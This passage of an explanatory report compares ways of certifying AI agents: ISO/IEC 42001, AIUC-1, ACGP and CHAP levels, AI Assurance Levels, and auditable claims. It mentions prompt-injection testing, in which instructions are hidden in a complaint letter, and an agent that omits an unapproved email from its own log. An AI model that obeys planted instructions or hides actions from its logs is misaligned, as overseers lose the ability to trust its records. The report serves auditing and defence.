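| "Every Corran office meets the global AI standard." | The certificate covers one office, and the sentence names neither the standard nor the certifier | "Northgate has certified the AI management system at Corran Software's Leeds office to ISO/IEC 42001:2023. The certificate does not cover our other offices." |

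A permitted sentence can still mislead. NQA's approved wording doesn't mention scope, and the second rewrite in the table will leave some readers thinking that Northgate examined the agent. Corran could add that Northgate didn't, but the rules don't require this.

### Who may audit an AI company

ISO/IEC 42006 also sets out the qualifications auditors need. Each auditor must have a university-level education or its equivalent, at least four years of full-time work in IT or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI. Each also needs 24 hours of training and either ten audit days or three management-system audits in the past five years. Together, the audit team must understand the kind of AI and the line of business involved, such as language processing in retail.

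Lead auditors should normally have trained on ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Few of those were available, so for a transition period running into 2027 a certifier may count three audits under the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001 instead. A buyer relying on a certificate from 2026 may therefore be relying on a lead auditor who is still fairly new to AI. Such an auditor can probably tell whether a company's risk assessments are real. They would be much less equipped to work out how a fraudster might talk the agent into a refund, but ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require that.

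The rules on consulting are stricter. ISO/IEC 17021-1 already bars certifiers from selling advice on management systems. ISO/IEC 42006 also bars them from advising their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI, information security, data protection or risk management. They may not carry out a client's internal audits either, even under another name such as "inspection" or "assessment". An auditor may tell Corran that nobody has documented the refund limit, but may not recommend a product that would enforce it. If Northgate had designed Corran's controls, its auditors would be auditing their own firm's work, which independent certification is meant to avoid.

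A client can withhold records, source code or raw data from the certifier, but it has to declare them before the audit. The audit goes ahead only if the certifier decides it can do a proper audit without them. A client can therefore hold a valid certificate even if no outsider has read its code.

### Checking a certificate

A buyer can check most of this in an hour or so.

1. Ask for the certificate, not the logo, and compare its scope, site and dates with what is on offer. If a subsidiary in another country built the agent, the certificate may not cover it.
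2. Ask the certifier whether the certificate is still in force. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1 it has to answer, and also to confirm the client's name, the standard, the scope and the location, though a client can have some details withheld in exceptional cases, for instance for security. The IAF also set up an online database of accredited certificates, CertSearch.
3. Look up the certifier on its accreditor's website and make sure that the accreditation includes ISO/IEC 42001. A certifier with accreditation only for ISO 9001 has shown nobody that it can audit AI.
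4. Check that the accreditor belongs to the Global ACI arrangement. Anyone can call itself an accreditation board.

The statement of applicability is also worth asking for. The certificate must identify which version of the statement it is based on, so the seller can't easily substitute a more favorable one.

In most places, certifiers can issue certificates without accreditation. Some unaccredited certifiers are competent firms still waiting for an accreditor to assess them, understandably, since the rules for auditing ISO/IEC 42001 only came out in 2025. An unaccredited certificate is worth about as much as the certifier's reputation, so the buyer should ask for the audit report and judge the work directly.

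Some companies sell a certificate within days, along with the policies it certifies. Such a certificate is worse than an honest self-attestation because it makes the certified company's customers think somebody has checked.

### AIUC-1, which certifies the agent

ISO/IEC 42001 does not answer the retailer's question about the agent itself. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is trying to answer it with AIUC-1, a standard that applies to particular agents. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors and a plan to build insurance, audits and certification for AI agents. AIUC attached the July 2026 version of the standard to its *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the international Financial Stability Board. That version has 51 active requirements, some of them optional, covering data and privacy, security, safety,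 reliability, accountability and harm to society.

AIUC's example is a refund agent that might make an unauthorised refund or use the wrong payment tool. The developer shows that the agent can call only approved tools, that transactions are limited in number or size, and that the system records each call. A tester then tries to get the agent to take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data and make decisions outside its job. Having a person approve sensitive actions is a supplementary control that the developer may leave out, so a retailer that sees an AIUC-1 certificate shouldn't assume that a person approves large refunds.

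Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), by the first audit firm that AIUC authorised, lays out the process. Together with AIUC's own account, it gives this division of labour:

| Task | Who does it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard and accrediting auditors | AIUC | Continuing |
| Finding gaps and helping the developer close them | AIUC | Before the tests |
| Testing the agent | AIUC | At least every 3 months |
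| Auditing the controls | An outside firm such as Schellman | Every year |
| Reviewing the results and issuing the certificate | AIUC | Every year |

The quarterly tests look for harmful answers, answers outside the agent's job, made-up facts, unsafe use of tools and risks that the customer has defined. They also include prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a complaint letter. According to Sensiba, another firm entering the business, the auditor reviews production code, configuration and logs, and the agent is tested with thousands of adversarial prompts. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, reports 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. All of this is much better evidence about an agent than an ordinary ISO/IEC 42001 audit, which includes none of it.

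AIUC-1 requires developers to "implement or document" guardrails against catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser points out that documents alone can satisfy some of the safety and society requirements, and advises buyers to look at the testing behind them. AIUC-1 also did not define "AI agent" when Zeltser reviewed it, so developers decided what counted as one and which agents to put forward.

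Schellman says the process usually takes four to eight weeks. Fin, which sells customer-service agents, gives a range of four to ten weeks in *AIUC-1 Certification*. Fin also says the certificate lasts 12 months, as long as testing continues at least every three months. By comparison, a management-system certificate lasts three years, with a shorter audit at least once a year.

In the three months between tests, a developer could change an agent substantially, even replacing its underlying model the day after it passes. In its advice to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC lists changes that should make a bank reassess an agent, including a new model, new prompts, new tools and wider permissions. AIUC-1 requires the developer to decide which changes need formal approval and to test those internally before release, so until the next quarterly test the certificate depends partly on the developer's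 unverified assurances.

### What AIUC-1 holders say

None of the 51 requirements covers how a holder may advertise its certificate, so any such rules would have to be in AIUC's contracts. Holders that are also in the Cloud Security Alliance's public STAR registry may add an AIUC-1 "Trustmark" to their listing. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that certification ordinarily indicates conformity with specified criteria and should not imply a guarantee of safety.

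Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, made a stronger claim. It announced in a press release that the certification "validates that Fieldguide's AI agents operate safely" in high-stakes work. In *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, BSI tells potential clients that the certificate helps them show that their agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough" for real use. The ISO/IEC 17021-1 rules would require a company to remove such claims about its management-system certificate.

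KPMG did better. CFO Dive reports that the company's certificate covers one named agent, aIQ Capture, which interviews staff about their expertise. It also quotes a KPMG representative who warned that certification "doesn't actually eliminate or provide immunity from risks." Readers of the announcement know which agent was tested and aren't led to expect too much.

### AIUC's several jobs

AIUC does four of the five tasks in the table above and also has an insurance business. Zeltser, who cites a similar argument by Zack Korman, compares this with the credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

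AIUC's help with closing gaps is the clearest departure from the ISO rules. By Schellman's account, AIUC's team works with the developer on its policies and technical implementation, and AIUC then tests the result. ISO/IEC 42006 and ISO/IEC 17065 both forbid certifiers to do this. Schellman stresses that it gives no advice itself, but it doesn't run the tests or issue the certificate. AIUC also accredits its own auditors, so "accredited" means only that the standard's owner approved them, with no national accreditor involved.

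AIUC's founders reply, as Zeltser reports, that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would bear losses on the agents it certifies. This is a reasonable argument, and few certifiers could make it, but its strength depends on who pays the claims. A bad year could ruin AIUC if it carried the risk itself. If it only sold another insurer's policies for a commission, that insurer would pay the claims, and AIUC would lose some income and suffer considerable embarrassment.

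An insurer's interests also differ from a buyer's. An insurer can profit from covering a risky agent by charging more, and it loses nothing on harm that the policy excludes. AIUC declares its commercial interest. It also warns that relying on a few assurance providers can become "a source of correlated false confidence", and this warning would apply to relying on AIUC too.

### What the accountants add

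*AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the AICPA announced a joint certification with AIUC on 19 October 2026. The AICPA, the American professional body for accountants, is responsible for SOC 2, a report in which an independent accountant assesses a company's controls over its information systems. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes the new product as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1 for AI agents.

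This should make AIUC-1 easier to sell, since many corporate buyers already ask suppliers for a SOC 2 report. It also brings in some outside supervision, because state boards license American accountants and can discipline them, and firms that do this work have it reviewed by other firms. AIUC's approval of its own auditors has no equivalent supervision.

However, the supervision covers the accountants. A SOC 2 report covers a company's controls, and an accountancy licence is no evidence that someone can judge a prompt-injection test. Unless someone independent of AIUC also checks the agent tests, the part that most interests the retailer will be about as trustworthy as before, despite the more famous name beside it. Bramwell reports that the partners call their product the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents, but a strict certifier would not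 allow the word "comprehensive".

The SOC 2 half is also about to change. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reported on 29 October that the AICPA had opened a consultation on revised criteria. Buyers comparing two joint certificates will need to check which criteria the accountants used.

IEEE, the engineering association, wrote criteria on transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy for its CertifAIEd programme, and it authorises assessors to apply them to particular AI products. Like AIUC-1, the programme certifies products, but it is mainly about ethics and was not designed around agents that use tools. IEEE also certifies people under the same name, so a company that advertises "IEEE CertifAIEd" may have had a product assessed or may only employ someone who passed an exam.

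### Cost and small developers

The usual objection to independent certification is that small developers can't afford it. Suppose an audit and a year of follow-up cost €15,000 (an invented figure). A two-person company with sales of €150,000 would spend 10% of its revenue on certification. A company with sales of €150 million would spend only 0.1%, even if it paid ten times as much. The large company also has compliance staff to prepare the paperwork, while the founders of the small one have to stop work on the product to do it.

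Part of the answer is that buyers pay for checking anyway. If the small company has 40 customers and each would otherwise spend €1,000 of staff time on a review, the total is €40,000. One audit that replaced all those reviews would save €25,000. However, the company would have to pay for the audit, while the savings would go to its customers. It could raise its prices to cover the cost, but only after it had found those customers.

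Certification schemes can also adjust to an organisation's size. Accredited certifiers set the length of an audit partly by the number of people involved, so a two-person company gets a short one. AIUC-1's optional requirement for a quality management system also scales with the organisation's size. Testing is harder to scale down, because a small company's refund agent can go wrong in as many ways as a large company's.

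Frequent releases are less of a problem for ISO/IEC 42001 certification than supporters of self-attestation suggest. The certificate covers how the company manages its AI, not the agent itself, so a new version of the agent doesn't put it out of date. A certificate for the agent does go out of date with each important change, and the developer then has to pay for retesting or let the claim lapse.

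The objection is strong against requiring every developer to get certified before mentioning a standard, but weaker where a mistake is expensive. The retailer could accept a self-attested agent for questions about delivery times and require a certified one for paying refunds. A small developer could then start with work that doesn't need certification and put off the audit until it had customers to help pay for it.

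Independence also adds to the cost. A small company that doesn't know how to meet ISO/IEC 42001 can't ask its certifier for advice, because of the ban on consulting, so it has to hire a second firm. AIUC offers the help and the certificate together, which is probably quicker and cheaper, but the ban exists to prevent that arrangement.

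## The case for withholding levels that cannot yet be tested

Neither an accredited auditor nor a member of the public with a copy of the test suite can check a product against a requirement that nobody knows how to test. People who hold the third position therefore want the standard owner to decide beforehand which levels developers may announce, known as claimable levels. The other levels could stay in the document for developers to read and try out, but nobody could advertise meeting them until there were tests.

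The main argument for withholding an untestable level is that companies can claim it before anyone can check their claims. Suppose a draft standard includes a "Safety-Critical" level, and it will take perhaps years to work out how to tell whether an agent qualifies. One developer puts the name on its website, a hospital's purchasing department copies it into a tender, and every other bidder then has to claim it too. Once the tests are ready, the standard owner has to tell forty companies, some of which probably sponsor its annual conference, that their claims may be false. It would have been much easier to withhold the level until then.

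Withholding a level also makes false claims easier to deter. While a level is untestable, the chance of detecting a false claim to it is close to zero. Once the level is withheld, an accuser needs only a screenshot of the advertisement and a link to the list of claimable levels, and doesn't have to prove anything about the agent. If this raised the chance of detection to 90%, a penalty of about $556,000 would outweigh the $500,000 gain in the earlier example.

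It is cheap, too. The standard owner edits a page, and no small developer has to hire an auditor.

### The ACGP rules

In the Agentic Cognitive Governance Protocol (ACGP), an open specification for governance layers, an agent describes each proposed action to a separate program called a steward. The steward scores the action for risk and returns ok, nudge, escalate, block or halt. In the refund example on ACGP's home page, *Stop Your AI Agent Before It Makes a $50,000 Mistake*, the steward approves $50 for a defective product and sends a suspicious request for $50,000 to a person.

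An ACGP draft from January 2026 offered three levels, Minimal, Standard and Complete, with Complete intended for mission-critical systems. Two months later the project reduced the three levels to one. The current rules are in ACGP's *Conformance* (ACGP-6), part of version 1.0.0-alpha.2, dated 12 March 2026.

| Name | What a developer may do with it |
|---|---|
| Standard | Claim it, after passing every test in the Standard suite |
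| Regulated Controls Badge | Add it to a Standard claim |
| Dev Mode | Use it for local development, but never cite it in a claim |
| Safety-Critical | Build and test the controls internally, but not advertise them as conformance |

Safety-Critical would add many requirements to Standard, including a kill switch, approval by two people at the highest of six tiers of oversight, signing keys in protected hardware, logs kept for seven years and a target of 99.99% uptime. ACGP says only that it keeps this material for its future plans. A lack of tests can't be the whole reason for withholding the level, because the test suite already includes some Safety-Critical tests. But several of the requirements are hard to test. An uptime of 99.99% allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year, so checking it takes about a year. Nobody who starts keeping logs now can show before 2033 that they have kept them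 for seven years, and a test could only check that the settings are right.

The March rules also raise the pass mark for a profile claim to 100%. In January it ranged from 95% to 99%, depending on the level, so a developer could have passed while failing the one test that mattered most to a buyer. The stricter mark makes mistakes in the tests more serious, and the specification seems to contain one. A sample scoring test gives five scores with their weights and an expected result of 0.8825, but the weighted average is 0.8860 and the permitted error is 0.0001. If the real suite used the same numbers, a program that calculated the average correctly would fail.

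After passing, the developer must publish a statement with five parts:

- the name and version of the implementation
- the profile
- any badge
- the version of the test suite and the date of the run
- known limitations or deviations

A buyer who reads the statement can't easily mistake which profile or version the claim covers, but the statement doesn't give the expiry date. The test report must include that date and a retesting schedule (the sample report is valid for one year), although the developer doesn't have to publish the report.

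If someone later finds that the product falls short, the deadline depends on how serious the problem is.

| Severity | Kind of problem | Deadline for fixing it |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Breach of a central safety or security rule | None: the developer must fix it at once and suspend the claim |
| Major | A feature that the profile demands is absent or doesn't work properly | 30 days |
| Minor | A small departure from the rules, or incomplete documentation | 90 days |

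If the developer misses the deadline, the claim has to be suspended or withdrawn.

### Six advertising sentences

Suppose Corran Software, the invented developer from earlier, sells a governance layer called Corran Gate. The table applies the March rules to six sentences its marketing department might like to use.

| Advertising sentence | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Corran Gate 4.2 is ACGP v1.0 Standard Conformant." | Permitted | This is the official wording, provided that Corran passed the whole suite and published its statement |
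| "Corran Gate 4.2 is ACGP v1.0 Standard Conformant + Regulated Controls Badge." | Permitted | The badge adds to a Standard claim, and Corran must pass its tests as well |
| "Corran Gate is ACGP Safety-Critical Conformant." | Forbidden | Nobody may claim this profile yet |
| "Switch on Dev Mode and be ACGP-conformant in five minutes." | Forbidden | No claim may cite Dev Mode |
| "Corran Gate has every ACGP Safety-Critical control, and we've tested them all." | Unclear | Corran may build and test the controls, but the rules don't settle whether it may advertise them without the word "conformant" |
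| "Corran Gate has the ACGP Regulated badge, so your refunds comply with the law." | Unclear | The badge should accompany a Standard claim, and there is no rule about legal promises |

The fifth sentence matters most, because the ban does very little if the rules permit it. ACGP forbids advertising Safety-Critical material "as an ACGP v1.0 alpha conformance claim". Read literally, this lets Corran use the Safety-Critical name as long as it doesn't claim conformance, and "Safety-Critical ready" would also be allowed. Most buyers wouldn't notice the difference. ACGP could fix this by stating whether the name of a withheld profile may appear in advertising at all.

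The Regulated badge covers five groups of controls: durable logs, privacy, retention, exportable evidence and cryptographic integrity. It doesn't require a kill switch or approval by two people. The controls it covers may all help a company meet its legal duties, but passing the tests doesn't establish that the company has complied with the law of any particular country, and "Regulated" sounds as though a regulator had been involved. With Safety-Critical withheld, Regulated is also the only badge a developer can add to look better than Standard, so withholding Safety-Critical pushes marketing departments towards the more misleading word.

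Some of ACGP's other pages are out of date. *Implementing Conformance*, ACGP's guide for developers, correctly lists Standard as the only profile they can claim now, but then says that "either profile" can claim the badge. ACGP's *Reference Documentation* still recommends the abolished Complete level for regulated industries and estimates that it takes one to two weeks to implement. A salesperson advertising "ACGP Complete" could therefore cite the standard owner's website, which supports the argument that level names spread.

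### Nobody to enforce the ban

Developers may run the ACGP tests themselves, so a Standard claim is still self-attestation. Withholding the top level does not stop a company from lying about the level below it.

It is also unclear who would stop a company from claiming the top level. The summary of ACGP-6 promises a certification process, but the document doesn't contain one. It names nobody to certify products, hear complaints or suspend claims. ACGP's *Roadmap*, last updated on 2 March 2026, ten days before ACGP-6 came out, listed a certification programme for the second quarter of the year.

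A trademark would help prevent misleading claims, as it does for "Certified Kubernetes". ACGP publishes its specifications under the CC BY 4.0 licence, which lets anyone copy and adapt them with credit but grants no trademark rights. ACGP sets no separate terms for the use of its name. Under its *Contributing* rules, maintainers review proposed changes, but there is no procedure for reporting a false claim. MeaningStack's *ACGP*, the download page for a Python package, lists the company as the package's developer and also has no terms about marks or certification.

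Another protocol, VCP, has at least reserved the name "VCP Certified" for a certification programme that doesn't exist yet, and its website states that it makes no claim of certification itself. But its trademark policy is unsettled, so it's unclear what would happen to someone who used the name anyway.

All this weakens the argument from deterrence. A ban makes a false claim much easier to detect, but detection does not deter if there is no penalty. Ordinary consumer law provides some penalty. The US Federal Trade Commission could treat "ACGP Safety-Critical Conformant" as deceptive because no such conformance exists, but its penalties for a first offence are weak.

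The deadlines have the same weakness. Suppose Corran Gate doesn't sign its messages for an agent at Governance Tier 3, the fourth of the six tiers. ACGP's *Messages & Wire Protocol* requires signatures from that tier upwards. If Corran classes the fault as a missing feature, it can keep its claim for 30 days while it fixes it, but if it classes the fault as a violation of core security, it has to suspend the claim at once. Since Corran makes that decision itself, it will presumably choose the 30 days. It may also never notice the fault, since ACGP's guide describes these signatures as recommended but not required for Standard.

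### How much "Standard" promises

A standard owner can be careful about its top level and still mislead buyers about the level below it. These are ACGP's requirements for handling data, with and without the badge.

| Control | Standard | Standard with the badge |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying data by sensitivity | Required | Required |
| Log that exposes tampering | Required | Required |
| Keeping records | Required, for at least 90 days | Required |
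| Encrypting stored data | Recommended | Required |
| Limiting access by job role | Recommended | Required |
| Privacy principles | Recommended | Required |
| Log that survives a crash | Optional | Required |
| Compliance reports | Optional | Required |

Our furniture retailer would probably assume that a product "conformant" with a governance standard encrypts its customers' bank details and limits which employees can read them, but a product at the Standard level doesn't have to do either.

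In the ACGP draft from January, Standard included both protections and required developers to keep records for a year. Within two months, Standard covered less, although its pass mark went up. The stated reason is to make adoption easier during the alpha stage. ACGP's maintainers expect to review the requirements before the stable release and may then make both protections mandatory. A buyer comparing Standard claims from different years will have to look up which version each one used.

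### CHAP's planned third level

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) describes a format for recording work that people and agents do together, such as who approved a refund and what they changed in the agent's draft. Version 0.2, published in June, also withholds its top level, so developers can claim the first two levels but not the third, which is only planned.

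- Minimal covers the basic messages, the handling of tasks and the evidence log.
- Recommended adds human review, separate modes for trying out new agents, and sturdier storage and recovery.
- Full (planned) requires every method in the catalogue, currently 39, as well as a link to an outside log and a successful test against a second, independent implementation.

Shahid and colleagues explain that the top level, Full, cannot be claimed until two sets of tests are finished, one for checking implementations against each other and one for the outside log. A developer can therefore judge how much work remains and help write the tests. ACGP publishes similar criteria, including working test vectors and implementations that can communicate with each other, for four preview features, but it has none for Safety-Critical.

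CHAP lets developers who have already done the extra work claim Recommended and list their additional methods in an addendum. Claiming a method that the product declares but doesn't implement counts as non-conformance. This is a good compromise because buyers learn what the product has without seeing the word "Full".

Shahid and colleagues think their two reference implementations already meet the interoperability requirement for the Full level, but both come from the same company's repository, so calling them "independent" is questionable. They do want an outside team to build a third. The Recommended level includes production-grade storage and written operating procedures, which test messages can't check. Shahid and colleagues also warn that the draft is not yet mature enough for a formal conformance claim of the kind used in established standards, so even the two available levels may be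 slightly premature.

Shahid and colleagues make more careful claims about legal compliance than those in ACGP. They state that CHAP does not by itself make a system compliant, and that compliance also depends on factors such as the use case, data quality and the organisation's processes.

### The AI Assurance Levels

ACGP and CHAP grade what a product does, while the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) grade how thoroughly an AI company has been audited. The top two AALs are out of reach for a different reason. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues) proposed the levels in January 2026 for developers of models no more than a year behind the most capable.

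| Level | What the auditors do | What they can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Spend a few weeks or months testing one system from outside, with some internal documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any deliberate concealment, and differences between documents and practice |
| AAL-2 | Spend months with partial access to the inner workings of key systems, repeat some of the company's tests and interview staff | Negligence, selective reporting of test results, and policies that staff don't follow | Hidden systems, and problems in areas they didn't sample |
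| AAL-3 | Work with the company for years, with full access to models and the authority to examine anything | Most concealment, and large training runs that the company didn't disclose | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Check continuously, with several unconnected teams, surprise inspections and tests of the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Completely new ways to cheat, and unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |

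An AAL-1 auditor might sign a statement that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, while an AAL-3 auditor could state that the company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with a lot of uncertainty, that AAL-1 costs $300,000 to $600,000 and AAL-2 costs $1 million or more. The two highest levels might cost several million dollars a year. These estimates are for companies like OpenAI, and a two-person developer of refund agents will not buy even AAL-1.

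In January they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

AAL-3 has to wait partly because the technology it requires is not ready. Auditors would need reliable records of what every large group of chips was doing, which are difficult to produce, and a far better understanding of how models work internally. A certificate would also have to lapse automatically after any important change, but there is no agreement on which changes are important. One method for letting auditors examine a model without revealing confidential information has been tried with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems not in production.

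The institutions these levels require are also missing. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay the auditors, and an oversight body must be able to inspect the audit. AAL-4 would probably need government involvement, as well as laboratories that take sample chips apart to look for tampering.

Several of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI, including METR, Apollo Research and AIUC. These organisations could benefit from more auditing, so the co-authors' judgement that the two most expensive levels aren't ready is more credible.

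Nobody owns the AAL names the way a standard's owner controls its levels, so Brundage and colleagues can't forbid anyone to use them. But an assurance level is harder to claim too early than a level of protection. A developer can sincerely believe that its agent is "Safety-Critical" before anyone has tested it, whereas a company that advertises AAL-3 is claiming that specific auditors did specific work, and a buyer can ask for their names. A company making that claim in December 2026 would also have to explain the timing, because AAL-3 requires an engagement lasting several years and the level was invented only eleven months earlier.

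There has been some progress since January. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September, reports that the heads of frontier AI companies have committed to hosting outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Such access is much closer to AAL-3 than to testing from outside. GovAI recommends that these evaluators work continuously, start with at least three areas (monitoring of internal agents, those agents' permissions, and model alignment), and publish detailed reports at least every quarter.

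Access solves only part of the problem, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims still depend entirely on the companies' own evaluations or on vendors they choose.

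In November, Desai (2026) criticised a White House agreement with AI companies for a "giant loophole" and asked who audits the auditors, in *Schellman CEO*. She has a commercial interest in the answer because her firm sells accredited AI assurance, but AAL-3 requires that the question be answered. The target of early 2027 looks optimistic, since it is only weeks away.

### Whether withholding discourages stronger controls

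One objection is that withholding a level punishes the developers who add the most safeguards. A kill switch and a second approver cost money, and a company that can't advertise them at a recognised level may decide not to add them.

In a hypothetical example, one developer spends $200,000 on Safety-Critical controls and another spends nothing. If both may announce the level and nobody can test it, each gains $500,000 in extra profit before the cost of the controls.

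| | Builds the controls | Only says so |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may claim the level | $300,000 | $500,000 |
| Nobody may claim the level | −$200,000 | $0 |

Either way, the developer that builds nothing comes out $200,000 ahead. Letting developers claim the level therefore gives them a financial reason to announce the controls but not to build them. It does help an honest company that was going to build them anyway recover the cost, and withholding the level removes that help. A rule like CHAP's addendum can reduce this loss by letting the company list what it has built.

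Developers also have reasons to build controls even without a label. A kill switch may save them from paying for a disaster, and a bank that buys an agent can insist on inspecting its controls, whatever the seller is allowed to advertise. A company that already has the controls in place can also be among the first to claim the level when it becomes available.

The objection gets stronger the longer a level stays closed. Test writers need working systems to try their tests on, so if developers are also waiting for the tests, neither group can make progress. Brundage and colleagues propose avoiding this with pilots, in which leading companies and auditors try out AAL-3 methods, and later AAL-4 methods, before anyone relies on the results. Brundage's organisation, AVERI, plans to run some audit pilots. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that the organisation's goal is to go "from 0 to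 1 rather than 1 to 100." A developer could truthfully advertise that it took part in a pilot without claiming the level.

The standard owner may also be in no hurry to open a withheld level. Companies that already hold the highest claimable level have little reason to want another one above it, and they may be the owner's main supporters. So an owner that withholds a level should publish the conditions for opening it, as CHAP does, and a date by which it will open the level, explain the delay or delete the level's name. ACGP has published neither for Safety-Critical.

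If ACGP withholds its Safety-Critical level, a less careful competitor can offer a level with the same name and no tests, and buyers who have learned to look for that name will find it there. A careful standard owner can't solve this problem alone.

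## The case for specific, checkable statements in place of badges

People who hold the fourth position want developers to replace the badge with a specific statement about the agent that records can prove or disprove. If developers don't advertise levels, a competitor can't exploit a level's good reputation.

A badge stands for dozens of facts, and the reader has to guess which ones. Our furniture retailer may expect something that the scheme doesn't require, such as encryption under "ACGP Standard" or human approval under AIUC-1. The developer never promised it either, so the retailer can't show that anybody lied.

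American criminal courts have had to work with both labels and specific statements. Forensic laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to estimate how strongly a DNA sample points to a suspect, and they must test the software before using it on real cases. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) compared five reports on such testing with ASB 018, the American standard for it. All five could count as compliant, yet they fell short of the standard's aims. Laboratories are supposed to restrict the software's use where it failed in testing, but none of the reports set any such limit. The standard's vague wording is part of the problem, because a laboratory can "address" or "consider" an issue with little or no testing.

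In *U.S. v. Anderson*, the court counted compliance with standards of this kind in favour of admitting the software's results. In *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, the laboratories had established the range of samples on which the software performed acceptably, and the courts excluded results from samples outside that range. A judge can check a sample against a stated range, but can do little with the claim "complies with ASB 018" except believe it.

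Critics call this kind of false comfort audit-washing. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* describes a poor audit as "at best meaningless" and warns that at worst it excuses the harms it should reduce. In one of its examples, an outside assessment of Google's privacy programme suggested perfect compliance, but during the same period Google lost several court rulings, some of which suggested that it had broken federal wiretapping law. Such assessments compare a company with its own goals rather than an external standard. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) similarly warn in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that internal auditing "easily becomes safety-washing".

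### What makes a claim auditable

The fullest account of what a checkable statement needs comes from Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. They call a claim auditable if it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

- the policy that the agent should follow, with its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle the matter and who writes each of them (an auditor must be able to obtain them)
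- the decision rule, meaning which evidence leads to which verdict

The idea of using checkable statements comes from accountancy. Before accepting a job under the assurance standard ISAE 3000, accountants ask whether the criteria are suitable and whether they can obtain the evidence. The claim "our agent is safe" immediately fails this test. Even "version 4.2 asks a person before any refund above 200 euros" isn't auditable yet, because it doesn't specify a period or any records.

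An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim. The claim is *contradicted* if the records establish that at least one action it covers broke the policy. It is *supported* if there is evidence that the records captured every such action and that each one complied. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record. A pass-or-fail badge has no "undecidable" option, so an auditor with incomplete logs must pass or fail a client without knowing whether it complied.

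*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the records lack a field that a policy depends on, nobody can decide whether the agent complied, however much else the log contains. For example, a log of a million refunds with no field for the approver can't show that anyone approved them.

### One claim about emails

Zhao and colleagues use the example of a firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. They invented the records for teaching and didn't run an agent. The firm claims that "a person approves every external email". The auditable version of this claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met policy P-7, version 3.

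P-7 requires a signed-in person to approve a grant, which is a permission from the firm's authorization server, before the email goes out. For this email, the grant must specify the recipient and the attachment's digital fingerprint. The auditor can use three records: the agent's own log, the server's log of grants, and the delivery log of the mail gateway that every external email must pass through. The table shows what the auditor can conclude under five different states of the evidence.

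| State | What the auditor has | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's settings, which include an approval step | The March claim is undecidable, because settings don't record emails |
| B | Three logs that agree on one email's recipient and attachment, with an approval four seconds before delivery | This email complied, but the claim needs a match for every other delivery too |
| C | An email to a press address that a user confirmed in the agent's chat window, with no grant in the server's complete log | This email broke P-7, so the March claim is contradicted |
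| D | An email with no grant in the agent's log, from an hour for which the firm has lost the server's log | This email is undecidable |
| E | A signed agent log that passes verification and lists three emails, while the gateway lists four from the same account | The fourth email is undecidable, because someone else may have used the account |

In State C, the only evidence that somebody clicked "confirm" comes from the agent's own interface, and P-7 requires a grant. This verdict is the surprising one, because most people would take the apparent click to mean that a person approved the email. Zhao and colleagues add that the verdict doesn't show that the user lacked the intent to send it.

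The rewritten claim is therefore stricter than the original in one way but looser in another, because it doesn't cover emails without attachments. An agent could paste a client's secrets into the body of such an email without contradicting the claim. If the firm passed the March audit and kept advertising that "a person approves every external email", it would be misleading people again.

### Why the agent's own log is not enough

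Zhao and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an auditor who sees only the agent's own log can't justifiably call a claim supported. They assume that the company may leave actions out of the log but never invents any, and that independent records are accurate and the company can't alter them.

Suppose the agent's log lists two emails, both properly approved. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent a third without approval and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, so an auditor who reads nothing else must give the same verdict in both. Either "supported" or "contradicted" would be wrong in one of the cases, so an auditor who must never be wrong can only answer "undecidable".

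To tell the histories apart, the auditor needs a record that the agent doesn't write and that would include the third email, such as the gateway's log.

The same reasoning applies to approvals. Suppose a manager approved a refund of €900 in one history and €90 in another. If only the company recorded the approval, or if the independent record omits the amount, the auditor sees the same records in both cases. The independent record must therefore tie the approval to the action's arguments, the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient and the amount. AIMS, an IETF working group's draft on agent identity, lists seven minimum fields for audit records, but they don't include these details.

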